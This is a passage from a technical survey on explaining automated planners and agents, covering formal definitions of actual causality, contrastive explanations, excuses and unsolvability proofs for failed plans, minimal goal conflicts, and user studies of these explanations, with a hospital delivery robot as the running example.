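and in the actual case $H = 1$, $U = 0$ and $D = 1$. If we set $H$ to 0, the backup rule makes $U = 1$ and the parcel still arrives. By the but-for test, going through the hall therefore did not cause the delivery. By the modified definition it did, because we may hold $U$ at its actual value of 0. With the door still locked and the hall unused, the parcel does not arrive.

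This result depends on the choice of variables. If we replace $H$ and $U$ with a single variable for the route, whose value is "hall" or "corridor", the route is no longer a cause, because changing it to "corridor" still delivers the parcel and there is nothing left to hold fixed. Halpern finds the same pattern in an example where an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track, and the two tracks later rejoin. Flipping the switch causes the train's arrival if the model has separate variables for "went left" and "went right", but not if it has one variable for the track.

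### Reading causes off a history of actions

Batusov and Soutchanski (2018), in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, criticized the Halpern-Pearl approach for lacking objective criteria for which imagined worlds to consider and for using equations that could express too little. They instead defined actual causality in the situation calculus, a logic that describes actions by their preconditions and effects, much as a planning task does. Their definition takes as input a recorded history and an outcome that was false at the start and true at the end.

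The direct cause is the action that made the outcome true for good. That action had to be possible, and the state had to be one in which it would have this effect. Together these requirements form a new condition, and the same question applies to it: which earlier action made it true for good? In symbols, if the direct cause of $\varphi$ is the action $a$, performed after the history $z$, the next step looks within $z$ for the cause of

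$$\mathcal{R}[a, \varphi] \wedge \text{Poss}(a).$$

$\mathcal{R}[a, \varphi]$ is what must hold before $a$ for $\varphi$ to hold after it, and $\text{Poss}(a)$ says that $a$ is possible. Repeating the step yields a chain of causes. For the hall plan it runs as follows:

1. Putting the parcel down made "parcel at ward" true. This required the robot to be at the ward with the parcel.
2. Moving from the hall to the ward achieved that. It required the robot to be in the hall with the parcel.
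3. Moving from the depot to the hall achieved that. It required the robot to be at the depot with the parcel.
4. Picking up the parcel achieved that. It required the robot and the parcel to be at the depot, which was true from the start, so the chain ends.

This procedure does not depend on what the robot would have done otherwise, so the backup rule makes no difference. The chain looks like the old causal links read backwards, but it corrects one of their faults. In a proof from causal links, the unlocking can count as necessary even if the fire door was open all along. The chain of achievement causes excludes such an unlocking because it made nothing true that was false before.

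The chain can still include surprising events. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026), which extends the approach to quantities that change continuously, has an example in which a system fails, is repaired, and fails again. The second failure is the direct cause of the outcome. The repair also counts as a cause, though few people would blame it, because the second failure would have been impossible without it.

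In 2021, Shakil Khan and Yves Lespérance extended the definition to what agents know about causes. Knowledge can itself be an effect, as when a message causes the nurse to know that the parcel has arrived. An agent can also know some causes of an outcome and be unsure of others. A nurse who sees the robot put the parcel down knows one cause of the delivery, but she may not know whether the robot came through the hall. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) added goals and intentions. In its example, a controller knows of a thunderstorm on a rescue drone's route and can inform the drone or ask it to adopt another goal. The causes of the drone's behaviour can then include a message that changed its goal.

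All this assumes that each action has one outcome. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) allows an action to have several possible outcomes, and the agent does not know which one occurs. An action certainly causes an effect if it is a cause in every way the history could have unfolded, and possibly causes it if it is a cause in at least one. Suppose the lock on the fire door sometimes sticks, the robot tries it twice, and the door is open afterwards. If nobody recorded which attempt worked, each attempt is a possible cause but not a certain one.

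Earlier work by the same group checked every way the history could have unfolded. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of actions, so twenty actions with two outcomes each give more than a million. The 2025 paper avoids much of this checking by working backwards from the effect to a condition on the initial state.

*A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (Liu and Belle, 2025) gives a simpler definition. The cause is the shortest opening stretch of the history after which the outcome stays true and without which it would not have come about. To test a stretch, Liu and Belle delete it, drop any later actions that have become impossible, and check whether the remaining actions still produce the outcome. The answer is unique, and the number of checks grows only slightly faster than the length of the history.

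Under Liu and Belle's definition, the cause in the hall plan is the whole plan, since the parcel reaches the ward only at the last step. This definition is simpler than Batusov and Soutchanski's, but it can include unnecessary actions. If the robot also unlocked the fire door for no reason on the way, that action would be part of the cause, whereas the Batusov-Soutchanski chain leaves it out. Liu and Belle prove that their cause always contains the whole chain.

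### Cases on which the definitions differ

The delivery with a backup rule shows how far apart the answers can be:

| Definition | Did going through the hall cause the delivery? |
|---|---|
| But-for test | No, because the robot would have used the corridor |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl, separate variables for hall and unlocking | Yes |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl, one variable for the route | No |
| Batusov and Soutchanski | Yes, both moves are in the chain |
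| Liu and Belle | Yes, as part of the whole plan |

There are other rival accounts of actual causation. For example, *Actual Causality in a Logical Setting* (Bochman, 2018) builds on the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect.

Even the "yes" of the modified definition can be challenged, because it depends on imagining a robot that avoids the hall and then fails to follow its own backup rule. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern had already added a theory of what is normal to the Halpern-Pearl definition, and a later version disregards imagined cases that are less normal than the actual one. He applies this to the train example, where it is abnormal for the train to stay off the left-hand track when the switch points left. By the same reasoning, the hall would no longer count as a cause of the delivery.

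*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) argues that adjusting for normality isn't enough and that existing definitions pay too little attention to the conditions under which an agent would choose an action. It proposes a definition that represents the information each agent acts on.

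They tested the older definitions on a card game, Goofspiel, in which the players took 12 actions in total. In most games, at least two actions failed their requirement under the modified definition, and at least three under the but-for test. Correcting for such failures changed the players' shares of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on how the researchers assigned responsibility. So the choice of definition matters if someone uses it to assign blame.

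Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and says the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. He also regards the dependence on variables as a strength. He thinks that if people care how an outcome came about, the model should have variables for the mechanism. Liu and Belle reply that such variables can build the answer into the model, which they call "cheating in some sense".

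In the delivery, though, the two sets of variables correspond to two reasonable questions. A nurse who asks how the parcel got here wants to hear about the hall. A manager considering closing the hall wants to know whether the parcel would have arrived anyway, so the but-for answer is useful to her. Someone can use the formal definitions to answer either question after deciding which one the person is asking.

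### Causes of the planner's choice

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, used the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to say exactly what an answer to "why P rather than Q?" contains. He follows Lipton's difference condition, by which the answer should cite a cause of the fact and the absence of a corresponding event in the case of the foil. A contrastive cause is therefore a pair,

$$\langle \vec{X} = \vec{x},\ \vec{X} = \vec{y} \rangle.$$

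The left side is part of an actual cause of the fact, and the right side would be part of a cause of the foil in some feasible hypothetical situation. The two sides must have no values in common, and the pair must include every such difference. If a program labels an insect a bee rather than a fly, the left side is "stinger, four wings" and the right side is "no stinger, two wings". The pair omits the legs because both insects have six, although the legs are a cause of the label "bee".

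Whether a contrastive cause is an explanation depends on what the explainee knows. Miller represents this knowledge as the set of situations the explainee considers possible. The fact must be true and the foil false in all of these situations. The explanation must be new to the explainee, so it must be true in some of the situations and false in others. It must also contain nothing superfluous.

Miller tries this out on a small planner with three actions:

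| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | $P_1$ | $G_1$ and $G_3$ |
| $A_2$ | $P_2$ | $G_2$ and $G_3$ |
| $A_3$ | none | $P_2$ |

The causal model represents the planner's choice rather than the world, so the order of cause and effect looks reversed. Goals and preconditions are causes, and the selection of an action is their effect. For instance, the planner selects $A_1$ if $P_1$ holds and $G_1$ or $G_3$ is a goal.

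Suppose that both preconditions hold and $G_1$ is the only goal, so the planner selects $A_1$. (Miller also makes $G_3$ a goal, but by his own rules the planner would then select $A_2$ too.) Someone asks why it chose $A_1$ rather than $A_2$. The contrastive cause is that $G_1$ is a goal and $G_2$ is not, whereas the foil, $A_2$, would require the reverse. If the questioner already knows that $G_1$ is a goal, the explanation need only say that $G_2$ is not.

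In another case, $G_2$ is the goal and $P_2$ is false, so the planner selects $A_3$ to make $A_2$ possible. This has the same structure as the fire door example, where $A_2$ is taking the corridor, $P_2$ is the door being unlocked, and $A_3$ is unlocking it. The explainee knows the goals and the selected actions, but not whether the door is locked. She asks why the robot is unlocking the door rather than taking the corridor.

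By Miller's definition, this case has no explanation, not even "Because it is locked." The robot would have taken the corridor if the door were unlocked, and she knows that it did not, so she can work out that the door is locked. Telling her so rules out nothing she still considered possible. Miller accepts this result because someone who can infer the answer does not need to be told. If she doesn't know that the corridor requires an unlocked door, she has something to learn, and the explanation consists of that precondition and the fact that the door is locked.

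Like model reconciliation, the definition assumes that the explainee draws every conclusion her knowledge allows, but a real nurse might well ask because she hasn't thought it through. Firm false beliefs are also a problem. A nurse who is sure that the door is open, and who trusts the planner, considers only situations in which the robot takes the corridor. But the definition requires the robot's actual choice to be true in every situation she considers possible. She therefore has to start doubting her belief before anything can count as an explanation for her, whereas model reconciliation starts from the false belief itself.

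Miller also covers questions about why two actual events differed, which planning researchers had mostly ignored. An example is why the robot went through the hall today but down the corridor yesterday. Both events happened, so nobody has to imagine a foil. If the fire door was unlocked yesterday but locked today, the answer is that pair of facts. Miller complains that many systems answer contrastive questions with two complete explanations and leave the listener to compare them. The side-by-side plans of Krarup and colleagues could be criticised on similar grounds, although they use colour to mark which actions differ.

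### Too many causes for one answer

A complete list of causes is usually too long for a person. Miller cites the philosopher Germund Hesslow's example of a barn fire, whose causes include a dropped cigarette, dry hay, missing sprinklers and oxygen in the air. Most people only want to hear about the cigarette. Formal definitions don't shorten the list by themselves. In most of the 12-action card games that Triantafyllou and colleagues studied, the modified definition yielded at least 13 actual causes. There can be more causes than actions because a cause can combine several actions.

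A foil shortens the list by removing everything the two cases share, but it requires a question with a clear alternative. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, also shorten answers to plain why-questions. They explain agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards and have no explicit model of their world. Their action-influence model is a graph of causes and effects in which each arrow is labelled with an action. In a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which helps the agent train more units and so destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings.

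A complete explanation of an action is the whole chain from the action to the rewards. A "minimally complete" one keeps only the immediate effect, the variables just before the reward, and the reward. To answer "why not build barracks?", the system finds the conditions under which the agent would have built them and reports how they differ from the actual ones. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot but would need three before barracks became the better choice. The resulting explanation is that the agent built a depot to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

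The researchers tested this on 120 people recruited online, divided evenly into four groups. One group saw no explanations. Another saw statements that an action was likely to increase a relevant variable, based on a template from Khan, Poupart and Black (2009). The other two saw causal explanations, one group in the short form and the other with more detail about individual actions. Participants watched five short clips of the agent playing and could ask why, or why not, about its actions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0.

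| Group | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| No explanations | 8.53 |

The short causal explanations did significantly better than no explanations (p = 0.006) and than the relevant-variable statements (p = 0.034). The detailed ones did not differ significantly from any other group. People also rated the short causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable statements, but not as significantly easier to understand. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction to develop, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player.

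This is better evidence than most earlier studies offered, because the study has a control group and measures what people could do with an explanation. The effect is moderate, though. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The best group scored about three points above that, and the control group about half a point above it. The study is also a weak test of shortening, because the chain in the paper's main example has no intermediate steps for the minimally complete explanation to leave out.

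In a longer chain, the omitted middle steps may be what the person needs. A minimal explanation in this style of why the robot moved from the depot to the hall would be that its goal was to be in the hall because the parcel has to be at the ward. This leaves out that the hall leads to the ward, which a newcomer may not know. Madumal and colleagues assume they know nothing about the person receiving the explanation, but accept that one could use her knowledge to choose which steps to keep.

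### Explaining failures

When an autonomous system fails, an engineer may want either to reproduce the failure to study it or to prevent it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) show in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* that these aims call for different explanations. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of elements in the scene that reproduces the failure when everything else is removed. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal from the original scene prevents the failure.

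Suppose the delivery robot fails because a bed blocks the hall and the key to the fire door is missing. The only sufficient explanation is the bed and the missing key together, since either problem alone would leave the robot a route. The bed and the missing key are each a necessary explanation, because fixing either one lets the parcel through. An engineer who wants to reproduce the failure needs the sufficient explanation, while a nurse who wants her parcel needs only one necessary explanation, such as the bed, which she can move.

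The main example in the paper is a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce one crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6, so removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent it. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two could not have caused it by themselves. Removing obstacle 6, which the car hit, would trivially prevent this crash, so the researchers set that answer aside.

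With 15 to 19 obstacles, there are too many combinations to simulate them all routinely. The researchers rank the obstacles by degree of responsibility, which is $1/k$ if the smallest necessary explanation containing the obstacle has $k$ members. They estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility from a sample of simulations and try those with the highest estimates first. This method took fewer runs than an exhaustive search in every setting they tested, but the size of the reduction varied widely. The average number of runs fell from 442 to 161 on one track with 15 obstacles, but only from 340 to 324 on another with 19.

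They also used necessary explanations to look for a similar scene without a crash, moving only the obstacles in the explanation. In the simpler of two simulators, this always succeeded within 400 runs, but so did random changes. In the harder simulator, it succeeded more often than random changes and than DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from passed and failed runs. The scenes it found were also closer to the original in almost every setting. These results are about finding repairs efficiently. The paper does not study whether such explanations help engineers understand failures better.

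### Where the causal model comes from

Every method described here needs someone to supply a causal model. Madumal and colleagues draw the causal graph by hand and acknowledge this as a weakness. They argue that people find it much easier to state which variables influence which than by how much, and that the graph can be tested against data. Their system learns the strength of each influence during training. To check the learned model, they used it to predict the agent's next action. With linear regression, the predictions were correct 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the method cannot represent accurately.

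For the car, Yaacov and colleagues rely mainly on a simulator. Their model has a variable for each obstacle, recording whether it is present, and one for whether the same failure occurs. To find out what would have happened without an obstacle, they remove it and rerun the simulation. This requires no knowledge of how the neural network works internally, but the answers can only be as accurate as the simulator. The explanations also cover only the obstacles, not what in the network made the car steer badly.

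Planning has an advantage here because a task description already models what each action requires and changes. Liu and Belle argue more generally that action theories offer one standard way to model a domain, whereas the Halpern-Pearl approach leaves the choice of variables open. The advantage shrinks when outcomes are uncertain. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that several causal models can fit the same probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. For example, if we know only that the lock on the fire door sticks one time in ten, we can't determine whether it would have stuck this morning.

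A task description also models the world, not the program that plans in it. One can find the causes of a planner's choice by changing the task and running the planner again. In the delivery task, the cost of 5 for unlocking is such a cause, even if the technician mistyped it. "The robot used the hall because its task description puts the cost of unlocking at 5" would then be a correct explanation of the choice, and the technician could tell from it which number to fix.

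## Conflicts among goals and tasks without a plan

Sometimes a task has no plan, as when the hall is closed and the key to the fire door is missing. The technician represents this by adding two facts to the delivery task, "hall open" and "key available". Going from the depot to the hall now requires "hall open", and unlocking the fire door requires "key available". Both facts are false at the start and no action makes them true, so the robot can pick up the parcel but can never leave the depot. A nurse who asks "why can't you deliver it?" may want to know what she can do about it, or she may doubt that delivery is impossible.

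### Excuses: what would have to change

Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) proposed in *Coming Up with Good Excuses* that a robot that cannot find a plan should name a small change to the task that would make one possible. They had worked on a household robot whose sensors often failed. If the camera missed an object on a table, the planner could not find a plan that used the object, and they wanted the robot to tell its user what had gone wrong.

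In their definition, an excuse changes the initial state and may also add objects, such as a spare key. It may not change a fact that contributes to the goal. Otherwise the robot could always reply that it would have succeeded if the parcel had been at the ward from the start. Dropping a goal doesn't count either, because people would not normally accept that as an excuse. The researchers also excluded changes to the actions, because there are far more ways to change them than to change the initial state, though they admitted that a missing "unlock" action may be the real fault.

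A task usually has several excuses, so Göbelbecker and colleagues grade them. An excuse is acceptable if no part of it would be enough on its own. "The hall is open and the key is here" is not acceptable because either change would be enough. "The fire door is unlocked" is acceptable, but the missing key is a better excuse because it explains the locked door: with the key, the robot could unlock the door itself. An excuse is good if no better one explains it. If each fact is given a penalty for changing it, the good excuse with the lowest penalty is perfect. If finding the key is less trouble than reopening the hall, the robot should ask for the key.

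Excuses can also explain each other in a circle. In one of the paper's examples, two locked rooms each contain the key to the other. The robot could open the second room if it had that room's key, and it could get that key if the second room were open. The researchers compare this to the children's song "There's a Hole in the Bucket" and accept both excuses as good.

How the technician writes the task also matters. If each possible location of the robot is a separate true-or-false fact, a planner could add "robot at ward" to the initial state and leave "robot at depot" true. The robot would then be in two places at once, and could pick up the parcel at the depot and put it down at the ward without moving. To prevent such excuses, the paper represents the robot's location as a single variable that takes one value at a time.

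An ordinary planner can find excuses. The system adds actions that change the initial state, allows them only before the first normal action, and gives them such high costs that the planner uses as few as possible. In tests on competition problems with facts or objects deleted, a fast search usually found an excuse within seconds, except in a storage domain. An optimal search, which looks for the lowest-cost excuse, often ran out of time. In one logistics problem damaged four times, the fast search found an excuse with a cost of 5.5 in 0.96 seconds, while the optimal search took 29 minutes to find one with a cost of 4.5.

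An excuse can be useful without proving anything about the original task. Suppose the building also has a service lift, which is in the task description but which the planner overlooks because of a bug. "I could deliver the parcel if I had the key" is still true, and the nurse can still solve her problem by fetching the key, but the excuse gives her no evidence that the robot needed the key.

### Certificates: proving that no plan exists

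Anyone can check a plan by working through its actions, but a planner's report that no plan exists is harder to check. To discourage guessing, the first competition for detecting unsolvable tasks, in 2016, disqualified planners from any domain where they wrongly reported a task as unsolvable. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) presents certificates of unsolvability that a separate program can verify.

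Their basic certificate is a set of states $S$ with three properties:

1. $S$ contains the initial state.
2. $S$ contains no goal state.
3. Every action that is possible in a state in $S$ leads to a state in $S$.

The robot starts inside this set and cannot leave it, so it can never reach the goal. For the closed hospital, one certificate is the set of all states that satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\neg\,\text{hall open} \wedge \neg\,\text{key available} \wedge \neg\,\text{door unlocked}\\
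&\wedge \neg\,\text{robot in hall} \wedge \neg\,\text{robot at ward} \wedge \neg\,\text{parcel at ward}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Picking up the parcel changes none of these six facts, and each of the other five actions needs one of them to be true. The formula leaves three facts open, so it describes eight states, although the robot can reach only two of them, one before and one after picking up the parcel. The extra states do no harm, and allowing them often lets a short formula describe a huge set of states.

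Such a certificate exists exactly when a task is unsolvable. If the robot can't reach a goal state, the set of states it can reach is itself a certificate. The practical problem is that a certificate may be enormous, even though the time needed to check one in a suitable format grows only polynomially with its length. In tests with one common heuristic, a planner proved 212 tasks unsolvable. It produced certificates for 64% of them within the time and memory limits, and the checker verified 90% of those certificates.

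A year later, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018), in *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks*, criticized their own certificates as monolithic and hard to understand. They replaced the single set with a proof in small steps. Call a state dead if no plan passes through it. Write $S[A]$ for the states that one action can reach from $S$, and $S_G$ for the goal states. A central rule is then

$$
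S[A] \subseteq S \cup S',\quad S' \text{ is dead},\quad S \cap S_G \text{ is dead} \;\Rightarrow\; S \text{ is dead}.
$$

In words, if every way out of $S$ leads through dead states, and $S$ contains no goal state that a plan could end in, then no plan enters $S$. The eight hospital states meet these conditions with an empty $S'$. The initial state is one of them, so it is dead and the task is unsolvable. These rules are sound and complete, according to the documentation of *Proof System for Certifying Unsolvability*, which is a formal version of them.

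Proofs of this kind can combine arguments from different heuristics, and a checker can identify the exact step that fails. They can also be much shorter than the older certificates. In one extreme case, the proof took up 60 KiB and the certificate 19.2 GiB. When the first proofs from one planner failed the check in two domains, Eriksson and colleagues found that the program computed a stronger heuristic than its published description defined.

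A developer can use such a proof to find an error like this, but even a correct proof may be useless to the nurse. The hospital certificate lists six false facts, and nothing in the three conditions separates the obstacles from their consequences. The nurse can change "key available", whereas "robot in hall" is false only because the robot is stuck. In a realistic task, the list might fill gigabytes.

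### The simplest model in which the task still fails

Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can’t You Do That HAL?*, made the same objection to certificates. They also argued that an excuse may not be enough for someone to understand why a complex task has no plan. Their method assumes that the user expects a plan because her understanding of the task is incomplete, and it looks for the minimum information she needs to see that the task is impossible.

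The method works with abstractions of the task, made by removing facts. Removing a fact can add plans but never takes any away. If a simplified task has no plan, neither does the full task, so the explanation can stay at the simpler level. The system searches for the smallest or lowest-cost set of facts to put back so that the simplified task becomes unsolvable.

Suppose the nurse might not know about "hall open", "key available", "door unlocked" or the robot's battery. Without these facts, both routes look usable. The nurse needs only "hall open" to rule out the hall. Ruling out the corridor takes both "door unlocked" and "key available", because the nurse has to know that the door is locked and that nobody has the key needed to unlock it. The explanation therefore contains these three facts and leaves out the battery.

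To make the failure easier to understand, the system also identifies a subgoal the robot can't reach. It can't extract subgoals from a task without plans, so it goes back one step to a slightly simpler version that can still be solved. From that version it collects landmarks, which in this method are conditions that every plan must achieve, and the order in which plans must achieve them. It then tests the landmarks in that order in the unsolvable version and reports the first one that fails.

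In the hospital, the reported subgoal depends on which fact the simpler version omits. If it omits "hall open", every plan uses the hall, so the first unreachable subgoal is being in the hall. If it omits "key available", the subgoal is an unlocked fire door, and if it omits "door unlocked", the subgoal is being at the ward. All three are correct, but the unlocked door is probably the most informative for the nurse, because she may know where to find a key.

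The same method can explain why a user's suggestion fails. The system adds the suggestion to the task as a constraint and explains why the constrained task has no plan. If a nurse insists on the corridor but forbids the unlocking, replanning reports only a failure, whereas Sreedharan and colleagues' method could show her that the corridor requires an unlocked door. In one of their tests, a group of rovers had eight goals but too little energy. The explanation consisted of the facts about energy and the two goals the rovers could not achieve.

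The researchers also asked people which explanations they preferred for a failed delivery plan in a written dialogue. In the first study, 37 of 39 people chose an explanation that named the unreachable subgoal, with or without an example of a failed plan, over a list of three failed plans. In the second, with 60 valid responses, 75.4% chose an explanation that named the subgoal over a single failed plan. However, two of the three options in each study named the subgoal, so random choices would have produced about 67%. The first result is far above that, but the second is not clearly different. Neither study tested whether people understood the failure.

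### Unavoidable waypoints in hybrid systems

*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (Sarwar and Ray, 2025) applies the idea of an unreachable subgoal to hybrid systems. In its example, a battery-powered rover on a 25-cell grid has to collect a soil sample and a rock sample and then drive to its base. Mountains and craters block some cells, and driving uphill drains the battery faster.

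Their method first ignores the battery and the details of the rover's motion, which leaves a map of cells and connections. It lists the paths to the goal up to a set length and looks for the longest sequence of cells that all of them visit in the same order, which is known as the longest common subsequence problem. In the example, every path visits cells 6, 1, 2, 3, 8, 13 and 14 in that order. Only cells 1 and 14, where the samples are, appear in the task description. The other five are waypoints that the terrain makes unavoidable.

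The method then restores the battery limit and tests each waypoint in turn. With 10 units of charge, the rover can reach cell 8 but not cell 13, so cell 13 is the explanation. An engineer learns roughly where the rover runs out of power, but still has to work out which slope or sample used too much. The result holds only for plans up to the chosen length.

Waypoints give little information when there are alternative routes. Some paths from the depot to the ward go through the hall and others take the corridor directly, and the two kinds share no place in between. If both routes are blocked, the first unreachable waypoint is the ward itself, which the nurse already knew the robot could not reach.

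Sarwar has also explained such failures with irreducible infeasible sets, a tool from linear programming. These are groups of constraints that cannot all hold together but become satisfiable if any one is dropped, and the same idea applies to goals.

### Goals that conflict

Göbelbecker and colleagues did not count dropping a goal as an excuse. But people often have more goals than they can achieve and need to decide which to give up. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, study tasks where every plan must achieve some goals, other goals are only desirable, and total cost is limited. They don't ask the user to rate the desirable goals in advance, because people may find this hard until they see what is possible.

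One approach explains a plan by the dependencies among plan properties. A plan property is something true or false of a whole plan, such as "the parcel arrives" or "the robot stays out of the hall". A property $p$ entails $q$ if every plan that satisfies $p$ also satisfies $q$. The answer to "why doesn't the plan satisfy $p$?" is a list of unwelcome properties that $p$ entails.

Suppose the hall is open again and the key is back. The nurse now has three goals: deliver the parcel ($D$), keep the fire door locked ($L$) and stay out of the hall ($H$). The robot goes through the hall, and she asks why. Replanning would show her the corridor plan, which unlocks the door, but not whether some other plan could deliver the parcel without using the hall or unlocking the door. Eifler and colleagues would answer that every plan that stays out of the hall either unlocks the fire door or leaves the parcel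 undelivered.

The last goal concerns the whole route rather than the final state, but a compilation like the ones for foils can turn it into an ordinary goal. Eifler and colleagues do this for properties that depend on which actions a plan contains. A second paper from 2020, *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, extends the method to properties expressed in temporal logic, such as visiting one place before another, and introduces much faster algorithms.

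### Minimal conflicts and minimal repairs

Two kinds of set describe such conflicts. Let $G$ be all the goals under discussion and $\tau(C)$ the task whose goals are $C$. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, which lets people ask about goal conflicts through a language model, define the sets as follows:

- A set $C \subseteq G$ is a minimal unsolvable subset if $\tau(C)$ is unsolvable but $\tau(C')$ is solvable for every $C' \subset C$.
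- A set $R \subseteq G$ is a minimal correction set if $\tau(G \setminus R)$ is solvable but $\tau(G \setminus R')$ is unsolvable for every $R' \subset R$.

The nurse cannot have all three of her goals, since the robot can reach the ward only through the hall or the unlocked fire door. But she can have any two:

| Goals | Plan that achieves them |
|---|---|
| Deliver, keep the door locked | Go through the hall |
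| Deliver, stay out of the hall | Unlock the door and take the corridor |
| Keep the door locked, stay out of the hall | Do nothing |

The only minimal unsolvable subset is therefore $\{D, L, H\}$. Giving up any one goal makes the other two achievable, so the minimal correction sets are $\{D\}$, $\{L\}$ and $\{H\}$.

In general, the nurse has to give up at least one goal from every minimal unsolvable subset, or that conflict will remain. A set that contains at least one member of each of several sets is called a hitting set. The minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal unsolvable subsets:

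$$\text{MCS}(G) = \text{HIT}(\text{MUS}(G)).$$

One minimal unsolvable subset can represent many dependencies. For example, $\{D, L, H\}$ implies that delivering rules out achieving both $L$ and $H$, and that delivering and staying out of the hall rules out $L$. Each way of dividing the three goals between the two sides of the dependency gives another, for a total of $2^3 = 8$.

The number of sets can still grow exponentially with the number of goals. If ten separate pairs of goals conflict, there are only ten minimal unsolvable subsets, but the user must give up one goal from each pair, which makes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ minimal correction sets. A shared budget can make both kinds of set numerous. Suppose a robot has 20 equally demanding deliveries and enough battery for any ten. Each of the 167,960 possible groups of eleven deliveries is then a minimal unsolvable subset, and each of the 184,756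 groups of ten is a minimal correction set.

Finding the sets can also take exponentially many calls to a planner. One algorithm by Eifler and colleagues starts with all the goals and removes them one at a time until the rest are achievable. For the nurse, it would test the full set and then the three pairs. Another starts with no goals and adds them one at a time. It would take eight tests here but works better when only small sets are achievable. A specific question reduces the work. If the nurse asks why the robot doesn't stay out of the hall, the system treats $H$ as compulsory and searches for conflicts only among the other goals.

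These sets help when goals compete with one another, but not when the obstacle is in the world. If the hall is closed and the key is missing, delivering the parcel is a minimal unsolvable subset by itself, and the only correction is to give up that goal. An excuse gives a far better answer, "fetch the key". The sets also don't explain why their members conflict, so a nurse who is told that she can't have all three goals may reasonably ask whether there is another way to the ward.

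### Do people choose better when they see the conflicts?

*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether showing people goal conflicts helps them make decisions. The study used three tasks: transporting packages by truck, organizing a family's afternoon, and collecting data with a Mars rover. Each task had 13 to 15 desirable properties and 25 to 102 minimal conflicts among them. Every property was worth a fixed number of points, and participants received a bonus that grew with the value of their best plan.

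For each task, the researchers collected results from 50 people with explanations and 50 without. Everyone could select properties, get a plan that satisfied them if one existed, and try again for up to 30 minutes. Only the explanation group could ask why a plan lacked some property or why there was no plan. The control group could therefore learn by trial and error, which makes this a harder test of the explanations than a comparison with people who see only one plan.

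People with explanations had the higher average score in all three tasks, but the size of the benefit varied:

| Task | Minimal conflicts | Advantage of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Family afternoon | 25 | Significant throughout |
| Transport | 37 | Significant from 15 minutes on |
| Mars rover | 102 | Not significant |

In the rover task, people with explanations made faster progress at first, but those without them almost caught up (p = 0.88 for the difference in means after 30 minutes). Among people who had already used the tool in an earlier task, the advantage was larger but still not significant. The researchers think experience mattered more here because the task combined limited resources with time windows and had many conflicts. In all three tasks, people rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness, so the ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in performance.

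The study has a control group and measures how well people decide, so it is good evidence that explaining conflicts can help people with trade-offs. But Eifler and colleagues excluded people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, and had no matching rule for the control group. This may have left more motivated people in the explanation group and exaggerated the effect. Participants could also tell from the points what mattered, which real users would have to work out for themselves.

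When the researchers asked the control group what explanations they would have liked, 16% of the answers described dependencies among properties, much like the ones the other group had seen. Another 14% were about the rules of the task. One person wanted to know whether a truck could leave a package for another truck to collect, and a second person wanted to know whether a truck could go back the way it came.

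## Experiments with people: preference, trust, understanding and performance

Experimenters can ask people which explanation they prefer, how much they trust the system and how well they think they understand it. They can also test what people have understood or what they can do with that understanding. The results often conflict, so how good an explanation appears depends partly on what the experimenter measures. In the study of goal conflicts by Eifler and colleagues, people rated the explanations highly even in the task where the explanations did not significantly improve their plans.

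### How a foil shortens an answer

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) reports an experiment that used several of these measures. A BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent usually chooses among plans that its programmer wrote in advance, rather than searching for a plan as the delivery robot does. These plans form a tree of goals, sub-goals and actions. In some branches the agent must carry out every step, and in others it chooses among alternatives, each available only when its condition holds.

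In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and can get it in three ways. The kitchen has poor free coffee but requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. A colleague called Ann has better coffee in her office, but only when she is in. A shop sells good coffee for money. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six factors. If the question is "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two remain:

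| Factor in the full answer | Does it stay in the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|
| The agent wants coffee from the kitchen | No, either card serves this goal |
| A staff card is available | No, this applies to both cards |
| Ann is not in her office | No, this is about the office, not the cards |
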